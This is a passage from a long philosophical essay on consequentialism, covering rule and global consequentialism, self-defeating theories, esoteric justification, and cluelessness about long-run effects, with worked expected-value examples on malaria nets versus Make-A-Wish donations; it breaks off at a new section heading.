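The philosopher Eric Wiland notes that Smart also thought rule utilitarianism was incoherent. If rules matter only because of the good they do, it seems arbitrary to keep one when breaking it would do more good. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, presents this charge and the collapse as two sides of a dilemma. Hooker replies that rule-consequentialists needn't have an overriding commitment to maximise the good. They might want above all to act in ways they can defend impartially, and believe that following the best rules achieves this. The theory itself contains only a test for rules and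 the claim that the rules that pass it determine what is right.

This reply works, but Hooker accepts that it is less secure if the argument for rule-consequentialism starts from a commitment to good consequences. Someone who keeps to the queue because they want the best outcomes still needs a reason not to break it when they know that doing so would be better. Hooker's theory can explain why breaking the queue would be wrong, but it can't show that this person's concern for outcomes requires them to keep to it.

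A similar difficulty arises when other people ignore the rules. Suppose the best code tells everyone to make a sacrifice for the environment, but hardly anyone does, and one person's sacrifice would achieve nothing. Lyons thought it would be unfair to require the sacrifice, and Douglas Portmore argues that the person has no sufficient reason to make it. Parfit replied that the best code should work well at different levels of acceptance, so it would include a rule against making sacrifices that do no good. Such a rule sensibly brings the code closer to what would do good in the circumstances, but the worry about collapse would return if rule-consequentialists kept adding rules like it.

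### Does global consequentialism add anything?

Rule-consequentialists judge rules by their consequences and then judge acts by the rules. Ord thinks there is no good reason to assess only rules directly, or only any other single kind of thing. If consequences matter, they matter for acts, rules, motives and institutions alike. A global consequentialist can therefore explain why honesty is a good trait and how to improve a rule, without treating an act as right because something else has good consequences. Ord argues that this theory is also simpler in one way, since it can apply the same test to everything.

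Ord distinguishes the best option of a certain kind from what ought to happen. Suppose that killing Helen would have the least bad consequences of any killing Maxwell could commit. Helen is then the best person for Maxwell to kill, but it doesn't follow that he ought to kill her, because killing nobody would be better. The same distinction applies to proxies. An official might find the best of five possible waiting-time targets and still do more good by having no target.

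The main objection to judging everything directly is that the judgments can conflict. A global consequentialist might tell the employee to use a procedure that leads to honest answers, but also tell her that giving the honest answer is wrong. Hooker called this objection "devastating" in an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article. By 2023 he had dropped the word and was referring readers to replies by Julia Driver and by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer.

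The conflict seems less serious once we separate the employee's choice of habit from her choice of answer. If she can tell one lie without weakening her habit, she can follow both judgments. If she can't, having the habit and telling the truth may be her best combination, even though the lie would have been better on its own. Juan is in the same position when he visits Linda instead of paying for the well. But the theory doesn't give the employee one verdict that covers both her habit and her answer, and someone who wants moral advice may find that unsatisfactory.

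Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, defends the view against this charge of inconsistency and then tests it against three common objections to act-consequentialism: that it gives the wrong verdicts, that it is self-defeating, and that it doesn't evaluate anything except acts. She concludes that global consequentialism can answer all three adequately. It most obviously helps with the third, since it evaluates motives and character as well as acts, and it can answer the second by not recommending a procedure with bad results. The first is harder to answer. A global consequentialist can say that people should have motives that rule out murder, but must still accept that a murder that does the most good isn't wrong.

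Greaves also thinks it is unclear whether global consequentialism is better than a view that just emphasises how good or bad everything is. Chappell (2009) takes this doubt further in *Ord on Global Consequentialism*, arguing that any consequentialist can use their view of what is good to rank motives and climates as well as acts. Calling the best climate "right" just gives it another label. Acts are different, because people can have reasons to do them as well as reasons to want someone to do them. Nobody has a reason of the first kind to bleed, even if bleeding would have good effects.

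In the comments on Chappell's post, Ord replied that a ranking of possible worlds doesn't by itself rank motives. Someone could still rank motives by how likely Hamlet would be to have them, so ranking them by their consequences requires a further principle. He also thought people could have reasons to be compassionate. Chappell answered that such claims are really about reasons to act or to want things.

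People can adopt, practise and abandon decision procedures, which makes them more like acts than climates are. But adopting a procedure is itself an act, so an act-consequentialist can already ask whether adopting it would be for the best. Ord and Chappell would give the same advice to an official deciding whether to adopt the queue rule. Global consequentialism is mainly useful as a reminder to ask this question about each proxy separately, instead of assuming that the best criterion for acts is also the best way to choose acts.

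### When a theory defeats itself

If people do better by not aiming at the good, consequentialism may seem to defeat itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguished two ways a theory can defeat itself, and Chappell explains both in *Parfit's Ethics* (2021).

A theory is *indirectly* self-defeating for an individual if, by trying to achieve the aims it gives them, they achieve those aims less well on the whole. Parfit's example is an egoist stranded in the desert. A driver would rescue him for a reward, but she can tell that he won't pay once he is home, because paying would no longer benefit him. She therefore leaves him there. The egoist reasons correctly, but being the kind of person who always does what is best for himself leaves him with worse options.

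A theory is *directly* self-defeating for a group when, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each of them are certain to be achieved less well than if nobody had. Suppose two parents who can't communicate can each give either 10 units of benefit to their own child or 15 to the other's. If common-sense morality tells them to put their own children first and both do, each child gets 10 units, whereas each would get 15 if both parents ignored it. Consequentialism gives both parents the same aim, to benefit the children as much as possible, so they would both choose the 15.

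Consequentialists can still fail as a group when what each person should do depends on what the others do. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, discusses two doctors, Slice and Patch, who could save a dying patient only by operating together. If only one turned up, the patient would have false hope and die in greater distress. Each doctor knows the other will stay home with a child who has a bad but not life-threatening case of flu, so each does best to stay home too, and the patient dies.

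Fullhart argues that a theory with this result can still be consistent. Slice should stay at home when Patch's absence is taken as given. But when the question is what the two doctors should do together, operating is one of the options, and they should choose it. These judgments concern different sets of options, so they don't contradict each other.

Fullhart also denies that such a theory fails to guide action. He imagines 100,000 people living under a dictatorship, whose electronic shackles stop working. If they all revolted they would win, but anyone who joins a failed revolt will face torture and execution, and there is no time to communicate. Each person can be nearly certain that somebody will lose their nerve. So each should keep the shackles on, although revolting together would be far better. A theory that gives this advice takes account of how the others are likely to act, which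 the plan for the whole group leaves out.

Fullhart defends only theories that are *directly* self-defeating. He sets indirect self-defeat aside, partly because people usually answer it with the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. His argument therefore doesn't show that consequentialists can justify proxies.

Chappell argues that indirect self-defeat doesn't make a moral theory false. Any sane moral theory requires people to prevent disasters. If a demon threatened a disaster unless everyone stopped believing the theory, the theory would require them to stop. This could happen to any sane theory, including the true one. If the truth of a moral theory doesn't depend on circumstances, a theory can't become false because circumstances make it harmful to believe. *Self-Defeat, Publicity, and Incoherence* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, similarly argues that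 rejecting theories for being self-defeating has intolerable implications. In *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008), however, Wiland resists Parfit's tolerance of indirectly self-defeating theories.

Chappell's argument defends the truth of consequentialism, but it doesn't show that an act is justified because it comes from a useful motive. Parfit imagined Clare, who has the best possible motives, including a strong love for her child that sometimes leads her to give the child a small benefit instead of giving a stranger a much larger one. Parfit thought that Clare acts wrongly in these cases but is blameless, because it would be wrong for her to lose the motives she acts on.

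Chappell objects with a case in which another demon will torture everyone forever unless someone takes a pill that makes them want other people to suffer. The person should take the pill and keep the desire afterwards. But if they then hurt someone for pleasure, the usefulness of the desire doesn't make them blameless. Chappell suggests that Clare deserves less criticism because she aims at something good, her child's well-being, even if she gives it too much weight.

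Before using a proxy's overall record to defend an act, an agent needs to know whether the good came from the acts the proxy leads to or from some other effect. The queue rule does good mostly through the choices it leads to, so its success is some reason to trust a typical choice that follows it. A reputation for revenge might do good only by deterring attacks, in which case every act of revenge could be harmful.

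### The same errors one level up

The usual defence of proxies is that consequentialists should use whichever decision procedure has the best results. Wiland (2010), in *The Limits of Maximization*, objects that this treats procedures exactly as direct consequentialists treat acts. All the reasons people fail to choose the best act can also make them fail to choose the best procedure. He concludes that consequentialism is self-defeating after all.

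Suppose the official stops estimating the value of each treatment and looks for the best treatment rule instead. There are many possible rules, their effects last for years, and the official may favour one that makes their own work easier. The official could look for a better method of choosing rules, but would then face the same difficulties in choosing between methods. At every level, the official has to judge which available procedure is best.

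Rule-consequentialists face a version of this problem. If the best code settles what is right, people who can't identify the best code can't be sure what is right. Hooker evaluates codes by their expected value, which helps because people can make informed judgments about the likely effects of different rules, as legislators try to do. But they still have to make those judgments.

One reply to Wiland is that people choose procedures much less often than acts, so they can spend more time on each choice. An official who spends 100 hours comparing rules and then treats 5,000 patients has spent just over a minute per patient. But a mistake in choosing a rule is repeated each time the rule is applied. If the chosen rule is worse than another by only 0.1 units per patient, the total loss over 5,000 patients is 500 units. People who choose rarely also have fewer chances to learn how to choose well.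 Choosing less often does save time, but it doesn't guarantee a better choice.

Feedback can help more if the official can compare rules. An official who uses only one rule never sees how the same patients would have fared under another. Suppose the official uses two rules in different clinics and assigns patients to the clinics at random. One rule is better by 0.2 units per patient, but patients' results vary with a standard deviation of 2 units. With 100 patients under each rule, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.28 units, so the worse rule could easily look better. With 1,600 under each, the standard error falls to 0.07 units, and the official will probably pick the better rule.

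This shows that errors needn't be as large at the higher level. But few people can run such a test on how to choose a career or bring up a child, and the official can run one only if patients' results can be measured within a reasonable time. For decisions whose main effects come centuries later, experience offers little help in choosing a procedure.

Another reply is that people can inherit procedures. Nobody starts life by choosing how to make choices, and the employee probably learned to be honest long before she could have estimated the effects of honesty, so she doesn't need to complete an infinite series of choices before she can act. Hooker similarly recommends that if two codes seem equally good, we choose the one closer to conventional morality, because social changes often have unexpected effects, which usually seem to be bad.

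People can start with inherited rules, but they still need a way to decide when to keep them. Someone who doubts an old rule has to judge whether it survived because it works or because it benefits powerful people. An official deciding how to use a new kind of treatment may have no rule to inherit, but can still start with a familiar method and correct its most obvious faults without first finding the best method.

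A regress of this kind can be harmless if each step matters less than the one before. Trammell (2021) proves something like this for a related regress, in which people are unsure how to act when they are unsure what morality or rationality requires. Under certain conditions, the levels converge on a definite value for each act. The result is about uncertainty over norms, so it doesn't show that estimates of procedures become more accurate. But suppose the official could save at most 100 units by improving the choice of treatments, 20 by improving the choice of rule, and 4 by improving the method of choosing rules. If the official would lose more than 4 units by thinking further about the method, they should stop there.

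Wiland is therefore right that proxies don't free consequentialists from making uncertain judgments. His argument works less well against the more modest claim that a well-chosen proxy usually does better than aiming at value directly. A person can know that a rule improves on direct aiming without knowing that it is the best rule, and this is often enough to justify using it.

### Keeping the justification secret

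If a proxy works best when people don't know why they have it, consequentialists may have a reason to hide their theory. Kang (2008), in *A Standard of Rightness or a Decision Procedure*, describes indirect utilitarians as treating utility as an "esoteric" criterion, one that judges conduct but doesn't guide it in practice. This needn't involve deception, since the employee can know that honesty is useful and still not think about usefulness when she answers her boss.

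Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that an open exception to a useful rule may encourage other people to break the rule when they shouldn't, but a secret exception sets no example. He concluded that it could be right to do in secret, or to recommend privately, what would be wrong to do or recommend in public. He also thought that utilitarians should keep this conclusion fairly quiet, since most people would misuse it.

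Bernard Williams objected to what he called "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. In such a society, an elite understands the real justification of morality and manages everyone else through rules they accept for other reasons. The people living under those rules can't question the justification because they don't know it.

Many philosophers rule this out with a publicity condition, which requires a moral code to be suitable for everyone to know about. Hooker accepts the condition and thinks it fits naturally with rule-consequentialism, because he judges a code by what would happen if nearly everyone accepted it. He quotes John Rawls's requirement that "general awareness of their universal acceptance would have desirable effects". *Self-Defeat, Publicity, and Incoherence* calls the publicity condition unreasonably demanding.

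De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They accept that consequentialism sometimes makes it right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly or to advocate in public. They argue that this also helps explain why people can have good reason to accept consequentialism while disapproving of some of its implications. The disapproval may be useful even when the act is right.

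Some cases that seem to call for secrecy don't need it. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Singer suggested that most well-off people give about 5% of their income to help the very poor. His argument implies they should give more, but he thought a modest public standard would raise more money. He explained this in the book, so the standard didn't depend on hiding the reason for it.

When an exception does depend on secrecy, the agent has to judge how likely it is to stay secret. Suppose an official could quietly move a patient up the queue and gain 10 units of value, but would destroy trust worth 2,000 units if anyone found out. If the chance of discovery is 0.3%, the exception has an expected value of 10 − 6, or 4 units. If the chance is 1%, the expected value is 10 − 20, or −10. Few people can tell such small risks apart, and someone who wants to make the exception will tend to underestimate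 them.

Secrecy also removes some of the best protection against a badly chosen rule. Patients who don't know about the official's exceptions can't object if those exceptions mostly benefit the official's friends, and other officials can't compare results. Consequentialists who worry about Wiland's objection therefore have a strong reason to be open about their rules, although, unlike someone who accepts the publicity condition, they can't say that secrecy is always wrong. The clinic official could post a notice explaining when staff may treat someone out of turn, while keeping patients' names and illnesses private. If patients object, the official may learn about a harm that the original estimate left out.

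## When long-run effects cannot be estimated

Consequentialists count effects on people who will live three centuries from now, who can't tell today's decision-makers when a rule harms them. If the distant effects of an act are much larger than the foreseeable ones, a careful estimate of the foreseeable ones may be little help in judging which act is best. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. An agent is clueless about two acts if they can't say whether the total consequences of one are better than, worse than or as good as those of the other.

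### Lenman's argument

James Lenman gave the problem its best-known form in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He starts from the fact that many acts change who is born. Killing someone or saving a life obviously does so, but Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, points out that trivial acts do too. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road may delay other people by a few seconds. If one of them conceives a child that day, a different sperm will almost certainly fertilise the egg, and a different child will be born.

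These effects spread without end. The child will do things that the other possible child would not have done and will alter the timing of further conceptions, so the number of people whose existence depends on the original act grows with each generation.

The foreseeable effects are therefore a tiny share of the total. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells a story about Johann Kühberger, a church musician in Passau, who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Lenman concludes that consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right, so their theory can't guide anyone.

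If acts change who is born, G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart were wrong to hope that effects would fade with time, like ripples on a pond. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that we also can't expect the good and bad effects to nearly cancel out. Suppose an act has *n* independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The typical size of the total grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. With 10,000 effects the total is on average about 80 units away from zero, and with a million it is about 800, while the old lady's safe crossing might be worth one unit.

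Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another. She adds that this is a problem for any moral theory that gives weight to consequences, not only for consequentialism.

### Cancelling in expectation

Jill, the doctor with three drugs, already had good reason not to aim at the act that would in fact be best. An agent who maximises expected value needs to assume only that the unknown effects cancel in expectation, which is much easier to defend than the claim that they actually cancel.

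Suppose helping the old lady has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the birth of a dictator who destroys 10 billion units of value. That possibility lowers the expected value of helping by 10 units. But for every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. If the two are equally probable, walking past also loses 10 units, and the two losses cancel. Feldman thought nobody could calculate an act's expected value, but Greaves replies that comparing two acts requires only the difference between their expected values, so matching terms drop out and nobody has to estimate them.

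Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when their evidence favours none of them. In this general form, the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that its cover has a single colour. Your evidence doesn't favour any particular way of listing the possibilities, but the probability of red is 1/2 if the list is "red" and "not red", and 1/7 if it is seven colours, including red.

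Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks that some restricted version must be true. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely give heads a probability of 1/2. Medical researchers also commonly begin with a "flat" prior, which treats the possibilities evenly before the data come in, so anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for trusting clinical trial results. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is less optimistic about defending the principle on its own, but argues that practical rationality as a whole can't do without it.

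This is a good answer in the old lady's case. The problem with the book arises because the possibilities can be divided up in many ways, but in her case each story about helping has an exactly matching story about walking past.

Lenman also thinks that a foreseeable benefit is a very weak reason to act when so much else is at stake. But if the old lady would otherwise break her hip, her pain would be just as bad whatever happens in the next thousand years. The distant effects only make this pain less likely to decide which act is best overall.

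In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) gives the statistical reply that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the effects of each act. This supports expected-value reasoning as long as people have some evidence about the pattern, but they have very little evidence about effects that take centuries to appear.

### Reasons on both sides

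In the cases so far, the agent has no more reason to expect a given distant effect from one act than from the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. She contrasts it with *complex* cluelessness, where the agent has some reason to think that one act's distant effects will tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the other act's, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

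Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators recommend it mainly because the nets prevent young children from dying. But preventing these deaths also changes the size of the population, and it isn't obvious how. The children who survive may have children of their own, but parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. Mogensen cites several studies which find that the fall in births offsets the lives saved, and several others which find that it offsets them only partly.

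Even if the direction of the effect on population were known, people would disagree about whether it was good. A larger population may put more strain on the environment, but it may also produce more inventions, and the additional lives may be good in themselves if they are worth living. Political effects matter too, since a government may do less for public health when foreign donors are paying for it.

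The arguments that the world is overpopulated rest on different evidence from the arguments that it is underpopulated, so considerations on one side have no exact counterparts on the other to cancel them. Greaves says that no plausible principle requires a person to be 50% confident of a claim just because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is worse than Greaves thinks. Whole acts are hard to classify as simple or complex. Helping the old lady may set an example of kindness or prolong her life, and such effects have no exact counterparts. It is safer to apply the distinction to each possible effect, and to ask how much of the difference between two acts comes from complex effects.

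Greaves also points out that complex cluelessness is everywhere. Governments face it when deciding whether to raise taxes, and individuals face it when choosing a job or deciding whether to have children. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. She leaves open whether they are right to be untroubled. If they are, donors may also be worrying too much about their charities.

### Sets of probabilities

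Someone who accepts standard expected-value theory could simply assign a probability to each possible effect and calculate the expected value. Greaves thinks this may be the right answer. Mogensen calls it naive, because the evidence about distant effects doesn't support any exact number. Both explore an alternative that represents the agent's beliefs with a credal set. This is a set of probability functions, each of which is one reasonable way to make the agent's indefinite beliefs precise. For example, the agent might say only that an event's probability is between 0.3 and 0.8, rather than exactly 0.47.

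An act now has a range of expected values instead of one, so the agent needs a new rule for choosing. Mogensen uses the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some other available act has a higher expected value on *every* probability function in the set.

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between the malaria charity and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges special experiences for critically ill children. The average wish costs about $7,500, while the evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Most people who want to do as much good as possible would therefore choose the malaria charity.

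*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) models the case with three beneficiaries. The only uncertainty is whether the world's resources will run out. The table gives the value for each beneficiary.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child who wants a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
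| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor pays for a wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3 on every probability function, so the expected value is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If the donor pays for nets, the larger population might use up resources faster, and the probability is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected value of the nets is 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15 at a probability of 0.3 and 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60 at 0.8.

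The nets are therefore better than the wish on some probability functions and worse on others, so the maximality rule permits either donation, even though the nets' foreseeable benefits are ten times as large. If *p* is the probability of depletion given the nets, their expected value is 60 − 150*p*. This equals the wish's expected value of 6 when *p* is 0.36, so the nets are better when *p* is lower and worse when it is higher.

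The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out any good that a larger population might do, but the result doesn't depend on these details. Whenever the uncertain effects are large compared with the foreseeable ones, a fairly small disagreement about a probability can reverse the ranking. Mogensen argues that we are actually in this situation, because even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction could outweigh the lives the nets save. He admits he can't prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be so spread out, and relies partly on intuition.

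Having two permitted options in this way is different from having two equally good ones. If the donations were equally good, improving the wish slightly would make it the better choice. But if the wish in the model brings the child 2 units instead of 1, its expected value rises from 6 to 7 while the nets still range from −60 to 15, so the rule still permits both. A small extra consideration will usually not settle the donor's choice.

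The maximality rule has a well-known fault, which the philosopher Adam Elga illustrated with a pair of bets. Suppose the probability of an event is between 0.3 and 0.8. One bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. A second bet, offered immediately afterwards, pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. As the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the expected value of the first bet falls from $7.50 to −$5, and that of the second rises from −$2.50 to $10. The rule therefore lets a person turn down both bets, although accepting both would have guaranteed a gain of $5.

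Other rules have their own drawbacks. Under one, the agent compares only the lowest expected value of each act, and so would choose the wish, at 6, over the nets, at −60. Mogensen finds this rule far too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality. Greaves considers permitting an act only if it is best on every function, but then neither donation would be permissible. Mogensen claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out.

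### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The donor in the model at least knows what could happen. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises an argument from an earlier series of essays that starts from the premise that people don't fully know what could happen. Some outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and others are familiar only in outline. For instance, "humanity settles other planets" covers both wonderful and terrible futures, so nobody can put a precise value on it.

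DiGiovanni's argument has three premises. The first is that an agent is justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds only if they have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give that act the higher expected value. The second is that an agent whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no reason to expect this of either act. The third is that people's understanding is that coarse for any two acts. If all three are true, nobody is ever justified in preferring one act to another because of its total consequences. People could still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

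DiGiovanni thinks that even if effects nobody has thought of are equally likely to favour either act, and so cancel like the stories about the old lady, this symmetry disappears as soon as people discover something. Suppose the health official assumes that the unknown effects of an antibiotic are balanced, and then a colleague explains that widespread use will breed resistant bacteria. The official should now take this harm into account, and should probably also revise their view of what else they have missed, since the remaining unknowns are very unlikely to still be perfectly balanced.

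This shows that perfect balance is hard to justify, but the third premise is a much stronger claim. DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare acts in more familiar settings, where they understand the mechanisms and have a record of success. He thinks they have neither for the total consequences of an act. That is convincing when the official is choosing between two large health programmes, but less so when the choice is between two equally effective tablets, one of which makes patients sick for an hour. The official knows that one tablet causes a definite harm, and has no particular reason to link either tablet with anything important in the far future.

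### Best guesses and fragile ones

Many critics defend precise guesses on the grounds that an agent has to do something, and refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the choice. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason for one option over the other. He objects to exact numbers because they are arbitrary, not because they are hard to produce. In the charity model, a donor whose best guess is 0.35 should buy nets and one whose best guess is 0.37 should grant the wish, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could favor one guess over the other.

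Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees there is a deep problem here but thinks credal sets misdescribe it. People usually have some sense of which probabilities are more reasonable than others, even within a wide range. Under the maximality rule this makes no difference, because a single function that ranks the options differently is enough to block a comparison. Credal sets can also make it impossible to learn. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias, and their set includes every possible view of it. However often the coin lands heads, some functions in the set will still give heads a low probability, because they started with so much weight on a bias towards tails.

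Lewis also cites forecasting results. In December 2017 a forecasting site asked whether any EU country besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the 27 countries, but quickly answered 10%. None did, and the forecast received an error score of 0.02, where 0 is perfect and a constant answer of 50% would score 0.5. Across many such questions Lewis scored about 0.23 and the median forecaster about 0.32. Someone who had refused to give a number would have missed good bets.

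These results show that rough guesses can be informative. But the questions were settled within a year or two, and nobody has checked a forecast of an act's effects over a thousand years. DiGiovanni adds that hunches about the far future may reflect something other than the truth, such as which scenarios people find interesting.

Lewis proposes that complex cluelessness consists in having *fragile* credences, which are best guesses that would probably change with more thought or evidence. A guess of 50% about a fair coin is resilient because no amount of reflection will change it. Guesses about the stories of the old lady are also resilient, so there is no point in investigating them. A guess about how population growth affects the future is fragile, and people who rely on it without further study are making a mistake, even if it is the right guess for now.

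The charity model shows how much further study could be worth. Suppose the donor thinks research is equally likely to put the probability of depletion, given the nets, at 0.3 or 0.8. At the average of 0.55, the nets have an expected value of −22.5 units, so without the research the donor should pay for the wish, which has an expected value of 6. With the research, the donor would be equally likely to buy nets, with an expected value of 15, or pay for the wish. The average of 15 and 6 is 10.5, which is 4.5 more than the donor could expect without the research, so the research is worth up to 4.5 units.

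This is useful advice when a question can be answered. It also explains why people feel more clueless about malaria nets than about crossing the road. But the calculation needs a probability for each result of the research, and DiGiovanni would call those probabilities arbitrary too. In his view, even time spent on research could have large unintended effects. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that it would be absurd if trying to become less clueless were no better justified than doing something at random.

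### Does maximality permit too much?

In August 2026 the same forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, held a competition for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who have all defended some form of cluelessness, and none of the essays significantly changed their minds.

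In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) considers an agent so clueless about some claim that its probability could be anything from below 0.01 to above 0.99. One option saves 100 lives if the claim is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. On some of the agent's probability functions, the first option saves less than one life in expectation, and on others the second does. Neither beats the certain option on all of them, so the maximality rule permits the agent to save just one life.

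The agent could instead flip a fair coin, taking the first option on heads and the second on tails. This plan saves 50 lives in expectation on every probability function, more than the certain option does. The agent is therefore justified in preferring the plan, so DiGiovanni's conclusion that no such preference is ever justified can't be right in general. Thornley also relies on a more general result, which the essay credits to a 1984 work by the economist David Pearce. Under certain technical conditions, if an act is not best on any function in the set, some random mixture of acts beats it on all of them.

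This result is harder to use in practice. Thornley suggested that a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish is never best, since no amount of reflection would show it to be better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that it might tie with them, and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work as it stands. Clifton also finds it odd to prefer tossing the coin to taking the certain option when, however the coin lands, the agent will no longer prefer the result to the certain option. The argument also doesn't settle the choice in the charity model, because each donation is best for some probabilities of depletion.

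In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) argues against the maximality rule. Suppose an act's expected value, compared with doing nothing, could be anywhere from slightly below zero to a million. Under the rule, neither option is better. But if a tiny piece of evidence then moves the lower limit just above zero, the act becomes better outright. Vinding thinks that an act can instead be better to a degree, and offers a formula for cases in which neither act has the higher expected value throughout. It subtracts the midpoint of one act's range from the midpoint of the other's, then divides by half the sum of the ranges' widths.

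In the charity model, the nets' range has a midpoint of −22.5 and a half-width of 37.5, while the wish is fixed at 6. The result is (−22.5 − 6) ÷ 37.5 = −0.76, which favours the wish fairly strongly. But if the highest reasonable probability of depletion were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the nets would range from 0 to 15 and the result would be (7.5 − 6) ÷ 7.5 = 0.2, which slightly favours the nets. DiGiovanni and Clifton raise this kind of objection because they think the limits of such ranges are hopelessly vague. Vinding offers the formula only as an illustration. It avoids the sudden jump, but it needs limits that a donor can't supply with any confidence.

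### What is left of direct aiming

Any act affects who is born later in countless ways, but these effects cancel in expectation, so an agent who aims directly at value can ignore them. Lenman's original argument is therefore a weak objection to aiming directly at value, although it does rule out aiming at the act that will actually be best.

Complex cluelessness is more serious. An agent who insists on precise probabilities can still maximise expected value, but two careful people with the same evidence and values may reach opposite conclusions, and neither can show that the other is wrong. An agent who uses a credal set and the maximality rule avoids this false precision, but will often find that aiming at value permits nearly every option. Such an agent can look for more evidence or choose on another basis, such as following a heuristic or setting aside the effects they are clueless about.

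How often this happens depends on how many choices have large, systematic effects on the future. Relieving a patient's pain probably has few such effects. Saving a life has more, since it changes the population, and national policies have more still. Askell thought direct aiming might suit choices of career and charity, and these choices leave people time to gather evidence. But they are also the choices where the answer is most likely to depend on unsettled questions about the distant future.

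## Acting only on the effects one can judge

A donor who can't compare the total consequences of two donations may still know that one would probably prevent a child's death, while the other would give a sick child a happy day. The donor could choose on that basis and ignore the distant future, using the foreseeable effects as a proxy for total value. In defence, the donor might argue that near-term value is evidence of total value, that unclear effects give no reason to prefer either donation, or that ignoring distant effects is a sensible shortcut.

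### Near-term value as evidence

Suppose an act has near-term value N and later value D, related by

D = b × N + noise

where the noise averages zero whatever N is. Total value is N + D, so an act with near-term value N has an expected total value of (1 + b) × N. Ranking acts by near-term value therefore gives the same order as ranking them by expected total value exactly when 1 + b is positive, which means that b is greater than −1.

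In the example of the malaria nets and the wish, the near-term values were 10 and 1.

| b | Expected total, nets | Expected total, wish | Better donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.5 | Nets |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | Nets |
| −0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | Nets |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −1.5 | −5 | −0.5 | Wish |

So later effects can undo half or even 90% of every near-term benefit without changing the ranking. The size of the noise doesn't matter either. If b is 0 and each donation's noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000, the nets have about a 50.3% chance of turning out better, but their expected value is still 9 units higher.

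The sceptic replies that the evidence doesn't rule out values of b below −1. In the model of resource depletion, the nets do 9 units more good than the wish in the near term but could leave future people as much as 75 units worse off than the wish would, which gives a b of about −8. The sceptic doesn't have to believe this figure. If a donor's credal set includes values of b on both sides of −1, some of its probability functions favour the nets and others the wish, so the maximality rule permits either. Researchers could follow children for thirty years and estimate b over that period, but most of D may come much later.

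The model also assumes that b is the same for both acts, but their later effects may well follow different patterns, because the nets change the size of the population and the wish doesn't. If the wish has no later effects on average, the nets are the better choice only if their b is above −0.9.

One entry in the 2026 competition for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument claimed that unawareness alone doesn't break the link between near-term and total value. People may be unaware of most of an act's later effects and still have some evidence about whether those effects will reverse the near-term ranking. To reach a conclusion about all acts, the sceptic has to show that people never have such evidence. The entry suggested education as a likely exception. Someone who learns to read can learn other things more easily, notice and correct mistakes, and use the skill almost anywhere. People also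 have selfish reasons to avoid the worst results of what they learn, and no similar reasons to avoid the good ones.

A commenter objected that education might just as easily speed up dangerous technologies or the intensive farming of animals, which is a serious problem for the example. The features of education that the entry lists are reasons to expect lasting effects, which would make b large but not necessarily positive. Self-interest is some reason to expect a positive b, though people often look after themselves at the expense of later generations. The entry is right that the sceptic needs more than unawareness, but it gives only weak grounds for confidence about any particular act.

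A donor who relies on near-term value in this way still aims at total value. The donor uses near-term value as a measure of total value, and would stop doing so if they learned that b was below −1.

### Two kinds of bracketing

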